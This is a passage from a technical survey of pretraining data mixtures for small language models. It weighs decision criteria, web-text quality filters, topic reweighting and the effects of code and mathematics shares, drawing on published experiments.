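Here $g$ is the gradient from the training data, $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient from the held-out text, and $H$ describes the curvature of the held-out loss. The first term measures how well the training data points the model towards the held-out text. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate, so at ordinary rates it can reverse the ranking.

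They therefore recommend training the small test models at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. Across 23 datasets, the ranking from small models trained this way had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each dataset. However, the datasets were ranked by loss on one broad collection of text, which favours datasets that resemble it.

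From experience, the Hugging Face team feels safe rejecting a change for a large model if it hurts a small one, but if the change helps, they want a longer test before relying on it. On that view, small-scale tests can rule out bad mixtures without showing which of the rest is best.

### Expected loss and maximum regret

The builder then has to choose among the remaining mixtures without knowing how each one affects each skill or what people will use the model for. Decision theory handles both unknowns by listing possible situations. A situation $s$ combines one use of the model with one set of curves relating shares to losses. Let $\ell_s(r)$ be the excess loss of mixture $r$ in situation $s$, which is its loss minus the lowest loss any mixture could reach in that situation.

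If the builder can assign a probability $p_s$ to each situation, the expected loss is the average weighted by those probabilities:

$$E(r) = \sum_s p_s\, \ell_s(r)$$

A builder who doesn't trust any such probabilities can use regret instead. The regret of a mixture in a given situation is how much worse it does than the best available mixture $r'$ would have done there. Its maximum regret is the largest of these differences:

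$$R(r) = \max_s \left[\ell_s(r) - \min_{r'} \ell_s(r')\right]$$

The builder picks the mixture with the smallest $E(r)$ or the smallest $R(r)$.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The model will be used for ordinary text, code or mathematics, and the excess loss on each depends only on that domain's share $r$:

- text: $0.40\,e^{-3r}$
- code: $1.0\,e^{-20r}$
- mathematics: $0.6\,e^{-30r}$

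Code and mathematics have the steepest curves. The builder is considering three mixtures and expects 80% of usage to be text, 10% code and 10% mathematics.

| Text / code / mathematics | Excess loss on text | On code | On mathematics | Expected loss | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.020 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.176 | 1.00 |
| 85 / 10 / 5 | 0.031 | 0.135 | 0.134 | 0.052 | 0.135 |
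| 50 / 40 / 10 | 0.089 | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0.074 | 0.069 |

The 85/10/5 mixture has the lowest expected loss. Compared with training on text alone, its loss is 0.011 higher on text and 0.865 lower on code, and the gain easily outweighs the sacrifice even though only a tenth of the use is code. The 50/40/10 mixture has the lowest maximum regret. Its worst case is text, where it is 0.069 behind the text-only model, while the 85/10/5 mixture could fall 0.135 behind on code.

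A rough forecast of how people will use the model is enough to choose a mixture. Of the three, 85/10/5 has the lowest expected loss when text makes up about 67 to 98% of use and code and mathematics split the rest equally. The text-only mixture has the lowest expected loss only when text exceeds about 98%.

The two criteria also give closer answers when the builder can choose any mixture. The lowest expected loss is 0.042, at about 75/15/10, and the lowest maximum regret is about 0.03, at about 72/18/10. Uncertainty about the curves also changes the result little. If the exponent for code is equally likely to be 10 or 30, instead of being 20, the mixture with the lowest expected loss moves to about 74/17/9, which gives code two more percentage points.

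Most of the benefit of spreading the budget in this example comes from diminishing returns, so even a builder who knew the curves and the pattern of use exactly would choose a mixture. Uncertainty adds a reason to include a domain whose first few percent might matter a lot.

Both criteria treat a given excess loss as equally bad in every domain, which may not match what users notice. Maximum regret also does not account for how likely each use is, so adding one unusual use to the list can shift tokens away from everything else.

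### How an even spread performs in practice

Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, provide the most direct test of hedging. They borrow a formula from finance, where investors balance the expected return on a portfolio against its risk. For a mixture with weights $w$, it maximises

$$w^{\top}\mu - w^{\top}\Sigma w$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is the estimated usefulness of each source and $\Sigma$ describes the risk that the estimates are wrong. If the builder has no reason to think one source more useful than another, the first term is the same for every mixture. If the risks are also equal and independent, the second term is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when the weights are equal.

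With equal weights, the model would train on small sources many times. A method called UniMax therefore spreads the budget as evenly as possible while capping the number of epochs for each source. It needs no test runs or forecast of how people will use the model.

Held and colleagues compared UniMax with eight other mixtures, including equal shares, shares proportional to the size of each source, a mixture set by hand for an earlier OLMo model, and several produced by automatic methods such as DoReMi. They trained models of 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters on 14 to 110 billion tokens, then scored each model by the probability it assigned to correct answers on tests of code, mathematics, translation, reasoning and general knowledge.

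UniMax had the best average rank at the largest scale and came first in a second set of runs, where the team shrank every source to imitate the repetition that a 1.6-trillion-token budget would cause. Nearly equal shares did well when data was plentiful and badly when it was scarce, and nearly proportional shares did the opposite.

An "even" spread depends on how the builder divides the data into sources. The collection in these experiments lists general web text as several sources. By calculation from the published sizes, UniMax gives each large source about 6% of a 100-billion-token budget, so the main code source gets about 6% and five large web sources together get about 30%. If the builder merged those five into one, web text would lose most of its share, although the documents would be the same. The result supports a broad mixture with limits on repetition, but it doesn't show that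 equal shares for web text, code and mathematics would work as well.

The team had enough compute to train a separate small model on each of 17 sources and estimate how useful each source was. A mixture based on those estimates beat UniMax's even spread. Each run would take roughly 40 H100 hours if the GPUs ran at about 40% of their peak speed. All 17 would take about 700 hours, nearly eight times NanoColibri's entire budget.

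Other comparisons show that simple rules are hard to beat. Chen and colleagues report that researchers still regard equal and proportional shares as strong baselines. *Aioli* (2024) found that every earlier automatic method it examined did worse than equal shares on at least one dataset.

An automatic method can also optimise for benchmarks that cover less than the builder needs. *GRAPE* (2025) reports a test of RegMix, a method that predicts good mixtures from many small runs. When optimised for six tests of science knowledge, common sense and logic, RegMix put about 80% of the mixture on crawled web text and almost eliminated every domain except web pages and books. None of the six tests required writing code, so there was little reason to keep any in the mixture. Adding tests of mathematics and medicine increased the web share further. A builder who uses such a method still has to guess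 how the model will be used when choosing the benchmarks.

### When hedging is the wrong choice

Spreading the training budget across many domains may leave a small model weak in all of them. The threshold experiments in the previous section showed that a model can learn almost none of a domain's facts, however long it trains, if that domain's share of the data is too small. A builder who splits 10% of the budget among ten specialised collections could put every one of them below its threshold.

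This is a good reason to hedge over a few broad domains and leave out the rest, or to cut a specialised collection down to the facts that matter most. It is a weaker argument against mixing at all, because Held and colleagues found that a broad mixture helped even at the smaller sizes in their range. Their scores measured probabilities, though, and at a low enough budget a model may solve hardly any GSM8K problems whatever the mixture. Mathematics data is then worth including only if it helps on other tasks or prepares the model for later training.

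The case for specialising is much stronger when the builder knows how the model will be used. *Soup-of-Experts* (2025) describes a method that weights pretraining domains so that the mixture resembles a small sample of the target text. Small models trained this way are much better specialists than models trained on the general mixture, but the paper notes that each new specialised model has to be trained from scratch.

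*The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) continues the training of general models that others had already pretrained. With a fixed amount of computing, training on domain text beat training on general text in the target domain at every size tested. Its authors had expected specialisation to matter less in larger models, which have room for both general and domain knowledge. At 14 billion parameters, above the range of small models, the specialised version reached a lower loss on the domain with 4.3 times less computing. Since every model had already had general pretraining, the result is weak evidence about training on a narrow domain from the start.

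The gain from specialising depends on how soon the curve flattens. In the invented example, a builder who knew that the model would only write code would improve the result by at most 0.0004 by putting the whole budget into code instead of using the 50/40/10 mixture. The gain could be much greater with real domains, because they can interfere with each other and may need far larger shares.

Builders who know how their model will be used may still want a mostly general mixture. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) studies models that are fine-tuned, or trained further, on specialised text after pretraining. Models did better after fine-tuning when a few percent of their pretraining data was also specialised text than when all of it was general web data. In one setting, 5% of the pretraining budget went to specialised text, repeated about 33 times, and the rest went to ordinary web text. A later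 section covers whether this early exposure also protects against forgetting.

A builder who knows of several uses in advance can postpone part of the choice of mixture. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) proposes training one model on all domains, copying it, and then training each copy on a single domain. The model learns grammar and other common skills once, in the shared phase, which can be short according to the paper. This suits a builder who can deploy several models, but someone who needs one model for everything still has to choose a mixture for it.

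Copying a published recipe may work better than specialising or guessing at a mixture oneself. Hugging Face advises builders to start from a proven setup and test every change to it. The main *Olmo 3* mixture is one candidate. It contains 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs, 6.9% code, 2.6% mathematical web pages, 0.9% LaTeX papers and a trace of encyclopedia text. To help choose these shares, its developers trained many 30-million-parameter models on 3 billion tokens each. Builders who copy the mixture benefit from those tests without having to run them. They are still hedging, because the mixture covers all the main kinds of text except synthetic data.

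The shares also reflect the budget they were chosen for. The Olmo 3 team limited repetition to roughly four to seven passes over any domain, and the mathematical pages had already reached that range, so scarcity may have held their share down. The same pages could fill a third of a 100-billion-token budget without repeating, so a builder who copies the percentage could be copying a limit that no longer applies. The mixture Hugging Face uses to test architectures at 1 billion parameters was designed for a smaller budget and contains 70% educational web pages, 20% Python code and 10% mathematics. The team chose it to give early signals on many benchmarks and doesn't present it as the best recipe for a finished model.

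Many builders don't need to pretrain. Hugging Face suggests first spending a few days testing whether an existing open model is good enough with prompting or further training. Someone who only wants a useful small model will usually do better that way than by training one from scratch on any mixture within their budget. Pretraining makes more sense for research, for unusual kinds of data or hardware, and for organisations that must know exactly what went into the model.

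## Web text: how much, and which kinds

To measure what an ordinary web crawl contains, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, took 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text after routine cleaning and sorted the pages into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. No topic exceeded 8.1% of the tokens. Entertainment, politics, business and sport were the largest topics, while science and technology made up only 4.1%. By format, personal blogs made up 22.9% of the tokens, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0% and comment sections 8.3%.

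Code, mathematics and scientific papers cover a much narrower range of subjects and styles than web text, and they seldom describe ordinary life. A HellaSwag question reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) shows why this matters. It describes a woman outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the correct continuation she gets the dog wet and it runs away again, while in one of the wrong ones she gets into the bath tub with the dog. A model can learn from blogs and how-to pages how such scenes usually go, but it can learn little about them from source code or proofs.

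### What a quality filter keeps

When Hugging Face built SmolLM3, it considered FineWeb-Edu and DCLM the strongest open English web datasets. Both come from Common Crawl, but their makers defined quality differently.

FineWeb-Edu is the educational subset of FineWeb, a cleaned web crawl of 15 trillion tokens. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the team had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier on those ratings. Running the classifier over FineWeb took 6,000 H100 hours. Keeping only pages that score 3 or more leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, less than 9% of the original. A threshold of 2 would leave 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Training on the stricter selection instead of unfiltered FineWeb raised MMLU from 33% to 37% and ARC from 46% to 57%.

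*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the examples used to train DCLM's classifier. The good ones were synthetic requests with answers and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, while the bad ones were random web pages. DCLM keeps the 3.8 trillion tokens that most resemble the good examples, so "quality" here means something close to a helpful answer. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) notes that news-style articles are common on the web but largely absent from the good examples, which may explain some of the classifier's odd scores.

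Measurements by Wettig and colleagues fit that explanation. They applied both classifiers to their crawl and compared what each kept. The figures are percentages of tokens.

| Topic or format | Ordinary crawl | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
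| Home and hobbies | 5.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

A quality filter therefore changes the mixture even when the web share stays the same. To measure how much of the benefit comes from this change, the team sampled random pages in the topic and format proportions that each filter had produced. They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks. The random pages recovered 84% of the gain from the FineWeb-Edu filter, but only 35% of the gain from the DCLM filter. FineWeb-Edu apparently helps mostly by changing the mix of topics and formats, while DCLM helps mostly by selecting better pages within each category.

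### The ratio of FineWeb-Edu to DCLM

*SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) compared the two datasets and two blends of them by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each for 350 billion tokens. OpenBookQA consists of elementary science questions, and CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge. Blend ratios list the share of FineWeb-Edu first.

| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu only | 60/40 | 40/60 | DCLM only |
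|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.5 | 37.0 | 36.5 | 35.5 |
| ARC | 57.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 | 53.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 41.9 | 41.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| HellaSwag | 60.1 | 62.2 | 61.4 | 62.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.2 | 38.5 | 39.9 | 40.1 |
| PIQA | 76.2 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |

FineWeb-Edu did better on knowledge and science, and DCLM did better on common sense. The gaps of about 4 points on ARC and CommonsenseQA are probably real. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found a similar gap on the easier part of ARC (56.0% against 50.3%), and the words in that test are also more common in FineWeb-Edu. Smaller differences are less reliable, because the 40/60 blend scored below both pure datasets on three of the six tests, which is hard to explain except as noise.

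Averaged over six tests, the 60/40 blend beats FineWeb-Edu alone by only 0.4 points. The better argument for the blend is its lower maximum regret, the criterion from the previous section. It trails the best of the four options by at most 1.6 points on any test, while FineWeb-Edu alone trails by as much as 3.9 and DCLM alone by as much as 4.0.

For SmolLM3, Hugging Face ran a wider sweep with a 3-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens per run, testing FineWeb-Edu and DCLM at ratios of 20/80, 40/60, 50/50, 60/40 and 80/20. FineWeb-Edu again helped with knowledge and science, and DCLM helped with common sense. The team found the best balance at 50/50 and 60/40, and chose 50/50 for the first stage of training. Adding Wikipedia, scientific papers and StackExchange questions made no difference to the scores, but the team kept them for variety.

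Another selection of educational pages gave a similar result. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) held mathematics at 10% and code at 20% and varied the remaining 70%. Mixing its own educational selection with DCLM gave the highest average score on general tests.

The best ratio can change during a long run. After 8 trillion tokens, Ben Allal and colleagues changed SmolLM2's ratio of FineWeb-Edu to DCLM from 60/40 to 40/60, because more DCLM now slightly improved MMLU in the multiple-choice format. For their models with 135 and 360 million parameters, they ran new tests at the full training length and chose a narrower mix. They scored DCLM with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, removed the pages that scored 0 and kept fewer of those that scored 1 or 2. A 50/50 split is a sensible default for a builder who cannot test several ratios, though it won't be the best choice for every run.

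### Reweighting topics

Topic labels let a builder set each topic's share of the web text. Wettig and colleagues chose these shares with the RegMix method. They trained 512 models of 50 million parameters, each on 1 billion tokens with a different mix of topics, and fitted a model that predicts bits per byte on MMLU and HellaSwag from the topic shares. Then they searched for the shares with the lowest predicted bits per byte, and did the same for formats.

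The search produced almost opposite mixtures for the two benchmarks. For MMLU, it raised science and technology from 4.1 to 26.3% and cut sports and fitness from 7.3 to 0.1%. For HellaSwag, it cut science and technology to 2.3% and raised home and hobbies from 5.9 to 16.5%. Among formats, it raised tutorials from 3.6 to 20.2% for HellaSwag. A topic mixture tuned for HellaSwag alone raised the HellaSwag score from 57.5 to 60.1%, but the average over nine benchmarks fell from 51.6 to 51.2%.

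The team therefore aimed for both benchmarks at once and trained the 1.4-billion-parameter models on the results.

| Training data | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crawl | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| Crawl, reweighted by topic | 31.4 | 56.2 | 53.7 |
| Crawl, reweighted by topic and format | 32.7 | 60.1 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3 | 56.0 | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter, reweighted by both | 34.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
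| DCLM filter | 33.4 | 59.0 | 55.1 |
| DCLM filter, reweighted by both | 33.8 | 63.1 | 56.1 |

Reweighting by topic alone raised the average score by 2.1 points, with much of the gain coming from science questions. The HellaSwag score fell, even though it was one of the targets, but reweighting by format as well fixed this. Reweighting also removed the main weakness of the FineWeb-Edu filter, which had scored below the ordinary crawl on HellaSwag. With the same topic and format shares, the two filters performed almost equally well.

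These gains come from tuning on two of the nine benchmarks, and none of the nine tests programming or mathematical problem-solving. The search also took a lot of compute for a small team. The 512 runs used about 360 H100 hours, roughly twice as many as training one of the final models, and the combined mixture needed a second set of runs for formats. The researchers published the labelled corpus and the chosen shares, so other builders can reuse them.

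NVIDIA's *CLIMB* replaces named topics with automatically formed clusters of similar documents. A 950-million-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture beat Meta's Llama 3.2 1B by an average of 2.0% over 12 reasoning tasks. The two models differ in far more than their mixtures, so a comparison with random sampling is more informative. Optimising the mixture for one field, such as social sciences, gained 5% over random sampling.

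### Experiments with 1 billion tokens or fewer

Some hobbyists test mixtures at a much smaller scale. *The 1 Billion Token Challenge* (2025), an article on Hugging Face's community blog, describes more than 50 runs with a 70-million-parameter model. The winning mixture was 50% PDFs, 30% DCLM and 20% FineWeb-Edu. Training the final model on 1 billion tokens took about eight hours on one GPU and cost about $50. The PDF text comes from Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), a collection of text from real documents in Common Crawl, although the article calls it "synthetic".

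The runs that compared mixtures used only 10 or 100 million tokens. Their results are reported as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. On wiki text, which was not among the training sources, the best mixture had a perplexity of 346, compared with 994 for DCLM alone and 4,846 for PDFs alone. A fixed mixture also beat every schedule that changed the shares during training. The best schedule reached 930.

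The scores on held-out text from the training sources are less believable. The PDF-only model had a perplexity of 6.8, or a loss of 1.9. OPEN-1B, with more than 20 times as many parameters and far more training, finished with a loss of 2.58. The texts differ, but a loss as low as 1.9 suggests the small model had memorised passages that also appeared in its test text.

The article's main result is that the final model reached over 90% of the performance of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. That is a very low bar on these benchmarks. On the five with a clear chance level, the small model averaged 36.3% and GPT-2 averaged 38.8%, while guessing would average about 35%, or 90% of GPT-2's score. On MMLU and the harder part of ARC, the small model scored below chance.

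It is unclear which mixture the published model used. codelion's upload note in *gpt-2-70m* gives it as 40-30-30. A follow-up article, *The Optimal Architecture for Small Language Models* (2025), used 50/30/20 for all its runs, so it did not retest that choice. The experiments are reasonable evidence that a model trained on a blend predicts unfamiliar text better than one trained on PDFs or DCLM alone, but weak evidence for those exact percentages. They included no code or mathematics datasets.

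### What suffers when the web share falls

Common sense seems to suffer first when a mixture has little web text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, which excludes most of the web. The paper compares 1.7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 28 billion tokens from this corpus or one of several others. The Common Pile model had the best scores on MMLU and ARC, ahead of one trained on FineWeb. On HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA, it was clearly worse than the FineWeb model, and worse even than a model trained on OSCAR, a lightly filtered web dataset. The paper suggests that the corpus has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens still lagged on HellaSwag and PIQA.

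*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses with another corpus containing little raw web text. Physical common sense also declines when code makes up too much of the training data.

Part of the drop on HellaSwag may come from how the test was made. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that HellaSwag's creators took many questions from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, and criticises the nonsensical text in some of them. A corpus without tutorials therefore lacks the test's style and subject matter. But scores on PIQA and CommonsenseQA fell too, so the difference in style probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

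A strict filter can remove as much everyday text as a large cut in the web share. In the ordinary crawl that Wettig and colleagues sorted, four topics (home and hobbies, sports and fitness, social life, and fashion and beauty) held 20.4% of the tokens. They held 6.1% after the FineWeb-Edu filter and 11.3% after the DCLM filter. In a mixture with 70% web text, these topics would make up about 14% of the whole token budget with the ordinary crawl, 4% with FineWeb-Edu and 8% with DCLM. Switching from the crawl to FineWeb-Edu at a constant web share therefore removes more of this text than cutting the crawl's share from 70% to 35%. The filtered pages are better in other ways, which is probably why HellaSwag fell by only 1.5 points. Still, a builder who lowers the web share to make room for code has more reason to include DCLM or tutorials in the remaining web text.

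Lowering the web share late in training seems safer. SmolLM2 began with 90% web text and ended with 58%, and its average on knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 55.5% to 60.2%. The later stages also brought more training, better data and a falling learning rate, so the smaller web share may not have caused any of the gain. By the end of the first stage, the model had already trained on about 5.4 trillion tokens of web text. A builder with 100 billion tokens in total can't train on nearly that much, so SmolLM2's final 58% is not evidence that the same share would be enough from the start.

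## Code: what it adds and what it displaces

Developers often include code in the training data even for models not intended for programming, because they expect it to improve general reasoning. This belief began with observations of finished models. According to Petty and colleagues, Fu and Khot suggested in 2022 that code partly explained why OpenAI's newer GPT-3 models handled complex reasoning better than the older ones, but outsiders could not check what else had changed between those models. An early experiment by Ma and colleagues also attributed better reasoning to code, but their model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the one without it on about 26.5 billion, so the extra training alone could explain the gain.

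Later teams controlled the amount of training more carefully, and the case for code as a general aid to reasoning has weakened. The evidence about what models lose when code displaces other data is more consistent.

### Where the 25% figure comes from

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. Their non-code text came from SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web pages, books, papers and encyclopedia articles. They removed everything from GitHub and the question site StackExchange, so that a model with "no code" saw almost nothing about programming. They tested the models on 11 benchmarks of reasoning in everyday language, two sets of factual questions, and two tests of Python programming.

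To find the best share of code, one study trained six models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, replacing different amounts of text with code. It reports changes in performance relative to the model trained without code.

| Code share | Language reasoning | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | no clear loss | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

Programming scores kept rising as the share of code increased to 100%. The model trained only on code scored 2.6 times as high as the one trained on 25% code, but it had seen four times as much code, so the first code tokens again raised scores the most per token.

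The model trained on 25% code had the best reasoning score, which is why people quote that share. But its relative gain of 3.4% is small, 1.7 points if the average score was 50%, and with one model per share, the random seed could explain it. The loss of world knowledge at 25% is equally small, but it grows steadily as the share of code rises, which noise would not cause.

The study's better-known result, an 8.2% relative gain in reasoning over a text-only model, comes from a different experiment with 400 billion tokens per model. The best model trained on half code and half text for the first 200 billion tokens, then on text with 10% code for the rest, so code made up 30% of its tokens overall. It also beat the text-only model by about 4% on world knowledge. A model that kept code at 50% throughout gained only 3.2% on reasoning and, by calculation from the published ratios, fell about 15%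 behind the text-only model on world knowledge. No model had the same 30% spread evenly over the run, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the amount of code from the effect of the order.

Aryabumi and colleagues also suggest varying the share of code during training rather than holding it at 25%. They suggest starting with a balanced mixture, reducing the code later, and including it again in a short final phase of high-quality data. In their tests, a final phase with 20% code raised reasoning scores by 3.6% and world knowledge scores by 10.1%. The same phase without code raised world knowledge scores by 3.1% and did not improve reasoning.

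A language model also compared open-ended answers to 200 prompts unrelated to programming. The full recipe won 37.7% of the comparisons and the text-only model won 33.7%, a difference of eight answers, which is too small to show much.

### Skills that gain and skills that lose

An average over many benchmarks can hide large effects in opposite directions. Petty and colleagues, whose arithmetic results appeared earlier, measured some of these effects separately. In one test, they fine-tuned each model to translate English sentences into a formal notation. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the model had to write an expression naming the action, the eater and the thing eaten. They then tested it on combinations of familiar words and grammatical structures that did not appear in the fine-tuning examples. In the fixed-budget runs, the line fitted to the results rises from 19% accuracy with no code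 to 33% with only code.

The models trained on more code were apparently better at working out what role each word plays, not just at producing tidier notation. When the researchers counted how often the parentheses in the output balanced, code made little difference.

Models trained on more code did worse on tasks with ordinary English output. These included turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the meaning shared by related words, recognising an implied yes or no, and answering general-knowledge questions such as how many legs horses have. Scores also fell in the additive runs, so displaced text cannot fully explain the decline. Competition for the model's limited capacity could account for the rest.

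The paper also reports results on the non-programming tasks in BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tests. In the fixed-budget runs, code widened the spread of results on multiple-choice tasks and significantly improved the quarter of tasks that benefited most, but the average change was not statistically significant. The paper's conclusion that code helps on balance is therefore stronger than these results support.

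### Lower estimates from later work

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to predict the scores of 92 existing open models on 12 benchmarks from their size, architecture and training data. A higher share of code correlated with better scores on HumanEval and worse scores on ARC, HellaSwag and other language tests. The drop in language scores appeared above roughly 20 to 25% code, and the team judged 15 to 25% a reasonable balance.

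That range is a compromise between programming and language performance. For the language tasks alone, the best share of code was about 8%. The team checked both figures by training 460-million-parameter models with different amounts of code, and the losses broadly agreed. This was a light test because the runs stopped after 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the planned schedule. The main analysis is observational, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Models trained on a lot of code are often built for programmers, and their developers probably made other choices that affect language scores.

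While preparing SmolLM3, Hugging Face tested the effect of code by training the full-size 3-billion-parameter model on 50 to 100 billion tokens per run. Using 25% code clearly lowered scores on HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU, and using 10% did no better on those tests than using none. The team kept code in the mixture because they wanted a model that could program.

Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, combined code shares of 25, 35 and 45% with each of three web datasets and tested the nine mixtures with models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters. HellaSwag scores fell as the code share rose, with correlations of −0.8 or stronger at both sizes. The correlation for PIQA was −0.77 in the larger model. SIQA and CommonsenseQA, which test social and general common sense, had positive correlations of 0.51 and 0.24, and scores on the harder part of ARC also tended to rise.

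With nine mixtures, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The declines on HellaSwag and PIQA exceed that threshold, but the gains on SIQA and CommonsenseQA do not.

Even the losses may not come from code. As the code share rose from 25 to 45%, web text fell from 65 to 25%, and curated sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers rose from 10 to 30%. All three shares changed together in fixed steps, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. One would expect scores on everyday physical common sense to drop when web text falls by 40 percentage points, and the extra encyclopedia articles and papers could equally explain the better science scores.

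Fine-tuning did not undo the differences between the models. Fan and colleagues trained every model further on instruction data, and HellaSwag scores before and after this training had a correlation of 0.99 at both sizes. If a poor mixture weakens a model's common-sense reasoning, builders cannot rely on instruction data to restore it.

### Pure code and code with explanations

"Code" can mean a bare program file or a tutorial with a paragraph of explanation every few lines. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They built a 10-trillion-token corpus with seven domains: web text, code, mixed code and language, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. The code domain contains standalone programs, mostly from GitHub, without comments or surrounding explanations. The mixed domain contains notebooks, question-and-answer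 pages and documents where code accompanies an explanation or a calculation.

The team trained mixture-of-experts models on the full mixture and on a version without pure code, keeping the mixed text in both. The training budget was fixed, so all the remaining domains grew in proportion to replace the code. The models were trained on only part of the corpus, for 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences. That is about 200 billion tokens if each sequence had 4,096 tokens, a common length.

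The model trained with pure code scored 14.38% lower on mathematics than the model trained without it, and the loss was larger on harder benchmarks. GSM8K hardly changed (+0.4%), while MATH fell by 22.6%, OlympiadBench by 47.2% and Minerva-Math by 71.5%. HellaSwag and PIQA each fell by a little over 2%. All these figures are relative, so small drops look large where scores are low. For example, a fall from 10% to 5% of problems solved counts as a 50% loss.

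The paper's appendix repeats the comparison using two ordinary (dense) models of 1 and 5 billion parameters and two smaller mixture-of-experts models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, and the last two columns average all the individual mathematics scores the appendix lists for each model.

| Model | MATH, with code | MATH, without | Olympiad, with code | Olympiad, without | Average, with code | Average, without |
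|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, dense | 22.8 | 25.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 24.1 | 25.4 |
| 5 billion, dense | 38.0 | 45.4 | 15.6 | 12.9 | 42.5 | 43.9 |
| 16 experts | 24.0 | 27.0 | 14.2 | 10.8 | 30.4 | 31.3 |
| 32 experts | 26.4 | 33.6 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 33.8 | 35.9 |

As in the main experiment, code lowered MATH scores in all four models. But it raised OlympiadBench scores in all four, which contradicts one of the main experiment's largest effects. It also raised Minerva-Math scores in both dense models. On average, code lowered the listed mathematics scores by 3 to 6%, less than half the headline figure. The paper's average for the 1-billion-parameter model shows a 20% loss, but that does not match the seven scores it lists.

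The loss of knowledge may matter more for a small model. Pure code lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 39.5% to 33.9% and its score on the easier part of ARC from 47.4% to 34.0%. The 5-billion-parameter model lost only 1.8 and 3.9 points on the same tests. This fits the idea that domains compete more for capacity in a small model, although scores this close to chance can also jump for other reasons, such as a model learning the answer format.

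The same runs show that a model needs pure code to program well, and that the notebooks and tutorials in the mixed domain were no substitute. The 1-billion-parameter model solved 40 of the 164 HumanEval problems when trained with pure code, but only 4 (2.4%) without it.

### Removing mathematics instead

In a parallel experiment, Zhao and colleagues removed the mathematics and kept the code. As expected, this reduced mathematical performance far more than adding code had. The 1-billion-parameter model's MATH score fell from 22.8% to 3.0%, and its GSM8K score fell from 27.0% to 11.0%.

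Including mathematics had mixed effects on programming. In the main experiment, it raised scores on two sets of competitive programming problems, CodeForces by 37.1% and LiveCodeBench by 11.3%. It lowered scores by 17.3% on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does, and by 6.1% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Few of these results held in the appendix checks, where CruxEval scores were higher with mathematics in all four models and LiveCodeBench scores were lower in three. Mathematics did seem to help the smallest model on HumanEval, where it scored 24.4% with mathematics and 9.1% without, but the 5-billion-parameter model showed no such gain.

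A small drop in commonsense performance was more consistent. Including mathematics lowered HellaSwag scores by 2.9% in the main experiment and by about 1.5 points in both dense models, probably because it left less room for everyday text.

### Mathematics that looks like code

If pure code does not improve reasoning, the benefit others reported might come from something code shares with other text, such as visible step-by-step structure. To test this, Zhao and colleagues looked for mathematical texts with the same property, which they call "cognitive scaffolds". They trained a simple text classifier on 200,000 samples each of code and ordinary web text to recognise the outward form of code. They then ran it over the mathematics domain and kept the documents it classified as code-like.

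A typical example states a problem and then works through it in labelled steps, with indented equations and a check at the end. The selected texts averaged 4.4 derivation steps, compared with 3.4 in the original data, and were over five times as long. More than half of their content was indented, which was almost never true of the originals.

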